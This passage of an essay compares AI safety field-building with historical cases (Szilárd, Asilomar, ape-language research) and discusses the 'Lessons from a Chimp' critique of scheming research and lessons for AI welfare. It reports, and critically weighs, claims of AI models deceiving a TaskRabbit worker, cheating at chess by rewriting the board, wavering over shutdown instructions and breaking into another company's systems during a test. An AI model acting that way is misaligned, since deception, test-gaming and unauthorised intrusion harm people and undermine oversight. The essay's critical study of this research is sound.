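The Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and could power an enormous bomb. He patented the idea in 1934. According to AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, the British authorities had agreed by 1936 to keep the patent secret. Keeping one patent secret could not stop other physicists from making the same discoveries. MIRI's *New report* (2015) on the study says that Szilárd had more success persuading colleagues to hold back sensitive results, until the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused. Joliot-Curie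 published a paper on the neutrons that splitting atoms release, and it led several governments to start weapons programmes.

Szilárd had trouble getting a president's attention himself, so he enlisted Albert Einstein, and in 1939 they alerted Franklin Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, but Grace concluded that it probably didn't cause the later rush to build the bomb. She thought Szilárd's secrecy had probably slowed the German project somewhat, though it was far behind for other reasons. Szilárd therefore had only a modest effect, even though he was right years in advance and had the support of the world's most famous scientist.

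Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis drew a harsher conclusion in their report on the bomb. They argued that Szilárd and other scientists had failed to influence how the government used it, and that anyone who wants reliable influence over a decision has to be the person making it. In *Linkpost*, a short review of their report, Langosco (2022) accepted only a weaker version, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they deal with. Either version implies that a better reputation would have got people to listen to the early Singularity Institute, but would not necessarily have changed what they did.

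The Asilomar conference of 1975 went more smoothly. Biologists had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried that the experiments might create dangerous microbes. They met in California to agree on precautions. The dangers turned out to be practically nonexistent, and experts still disagree about whether the biologists should have known this. MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Asilomar says the conference appears to have made laboratories safer in general. The conference also plausibly prevented regulation and improved scientists' relations with the public.

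These scientists raised a false alarm, and their reputation probably improved. Yudkowsky's early alarm about nanotechnology has hurt his reputation, since his critics still cite it. The biologists were warning about their own experiments and accepted limits on their own work, so their warning was hard to mistake for self-promotion. They also called for precautions that they could drop when the danger failed to appear, and they did not predict that everyone would die. But the risk they had in mind was immediate, and a warning about machines that might not exist for decades can't be resolved as quickly.

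MIRI said that nobody had separately vetted Grace's conclusions, and it had an obvious interest in whether early warnings work. The same few episodes also recur in this research. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases that seemed somewhat similar to AI development, and two of them were Grace's cases, Szilárd and Asilomar. It lists support from credentialed scientists among the factors that make self-governance more likely, which agrees with Grace's cases partly because it includes them.

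Ord (2022), an Oxford philosopher who wrote a history of the atomic bomb for people working on AI, suggested treating that history as "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than a map. This seems about right for all of these comparisons. They can reveal a danger that nobody had thought of, but they can't show how common it is.

### Chimpanzees and scheming

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) raises concerns mainly about how AI-safety researchers deal with evidence, whereas the other comparisons are mostly about how the field's founders dealt with outsiders. The team, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to talk.

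Research on ape language began with great excitement. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their child and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people took this as proof that she could combine words to make new meanings. Francine Patterson claimed more than a thousand signs for Koko, a gorilla. But the researchers loved their animals, wrote down the most impressive moments, and didn't calculate how often such combinations would occur by chance.

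Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, had hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for wild apes. He recorded every session and counted the signs. He found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence", 16 signs long, was mostly a jumble of "give", "orange", "me" and "eat". Nim had learned that gesturing would get him an orange. After Terrace published this, funders withdrew from the whole field of ape language research.

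Summerfield and colleagues found four similar faults in research on scheming: it relied on anecdotes, often lacked control groups, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described the results in language normally used for human minds. Their best-known example is a report that GPT-4 had tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving an anti-bot test. Journalists seldom mentioned that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model. In another study, researchers said that AI models "often" cheated at chess. One model tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but the definition of cheating also included surprising moves, which might have been merely bad ones.

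They also proposed a test. Many studies give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to let itself be switched off, and report it as alarming when the model wavers. Researchers could instead give a model conflicting instructions about which of two desserts to recommend. If it wavered just as much, the result would show that models handle contradictory instructions badly, and that only the shutdown scenario made this seem frightening.

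Summerfield and colleagues explain these faults partly in social terms. Most of the papers came from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a close community that already expected superhuman AI soon, and as far as they could see, none of the main studies they discussed had been through formal peer review. This resembles the Gardners' household more than cryonics, because these researchers were surrounded by people who hoped, or feared, that they would find the same thing, and nobody was keeping them out.

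The comparison is fair about the methods but less so about the likely outcome. Chimpanzees did not get better at grammar between 1970 and 1980, but AI models improve every few months, so a weak result today may be a strong one next year. A single recorded anecdote can also show that a model is able to do something harmful, though not how often it would. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, which makes it harder to say that harmful behaviour happens only in invented stories. Establishing whether those agents were scheming, however, needs the kind of theory that Summerfield and colleagues asked for.

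They also said that they took the risks seriously and were not arguing that scheming was impossible or even unlikely. The danger in their story is that exaggerated claims can ruin a whole field once somebody checks them. AI safety has some protection, because these critics worked inside it and much of the research they criticised comes with public code and data. But Terrace was also an insider, and he finished his counting too late to help his colleagues.

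### AI safety as a lesson for AI welfare

People working on AI welfare are now studying the history of AI safety for lessons. AI welfare is the study of whether AI systems could have interests that deserve protection, and what people should do if they might. In *Is AI welfare work puntable?*, Delaney makes a rough guess that the field has 50 to 100 times less money than AI safety. Its advocates also have to convince people of something that sounds at least as strange as superintelligence did in 2000.

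Some people working on AI welfare want to learn from AI safety's mistakes. In *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?*, guneyulasturker (2025), who was planning to start an AI welfare organisation, thought that effective altruists had done a pretty good job of building AI safety, but mentioned a common complaint that they had trained too many researchers compared with other kinds of staff. A commenter thought instead that AI safety had assumed from the beginning that any capable AI would behave like an animal struggling to survive, had neglected other ways of building intelligent systems, and was now passing the habit on to AI welfare. The commenter recommended starting with Drexler, the founder of molecular nanotechnology.

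If that is right, the field's worst mistake was in how it framed the problem and had little to do with public relations. The founders of bioethics set the terms in which medical students would think for decades, and the founders of AI safety may have done the same by picturing a single machine pursuing a goal. A bad reputation can fade within a few years once better-known people take up a cause, but it is much harder for people in a field to notice that they have been asking the wrong question.

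*Digital minds governance* examined what society should do while nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious, using interviews with 29 experts conducted between February and April 2026. The experts generally preferred to build institutions quietly and gradually, and many feared that loud public campaigns would backfire. Almost all opposed new laws for now. *Is AI welfare work puntable?* adds that research should be interesting enough to attract newcomers, but that low-quality work would give the field a bad name.

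This is almost exactly the lesson of cryonics, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *Digital minds governance* acknowledges that its interviewees came disproportionately from AI safety research in the United States and Britain, so many of them were probably drawing on the same history and perhaps the same regrets. MIRI's leaders lived through that history too, yet they returned to publicity in 2024 because they thought time was short. Most people in AI welfare think it is still early.

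The experts interviewed partly saw the risk of working quietly. They noted that many people may come to believe that AI systems are conscious, which could lead to better protection for the systems but could also help companies manipulate the public. If advocates wait until they have solid results, people with worse arguments may settle the question first, much as bioethicists settled medical ethics while doctors were busy with other things.

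Nobody knows yet how AI welfare will turn out, so its founders could still record for historians which choices they expect to matter and how large they think the field will be in ten years. None of Muehlhauser's eight fields offers that opportunity. The study already includes what 29 people recommended in the spring of 2026, although it paraphrases their answers without naming them, and not everyone was asked the same questions.
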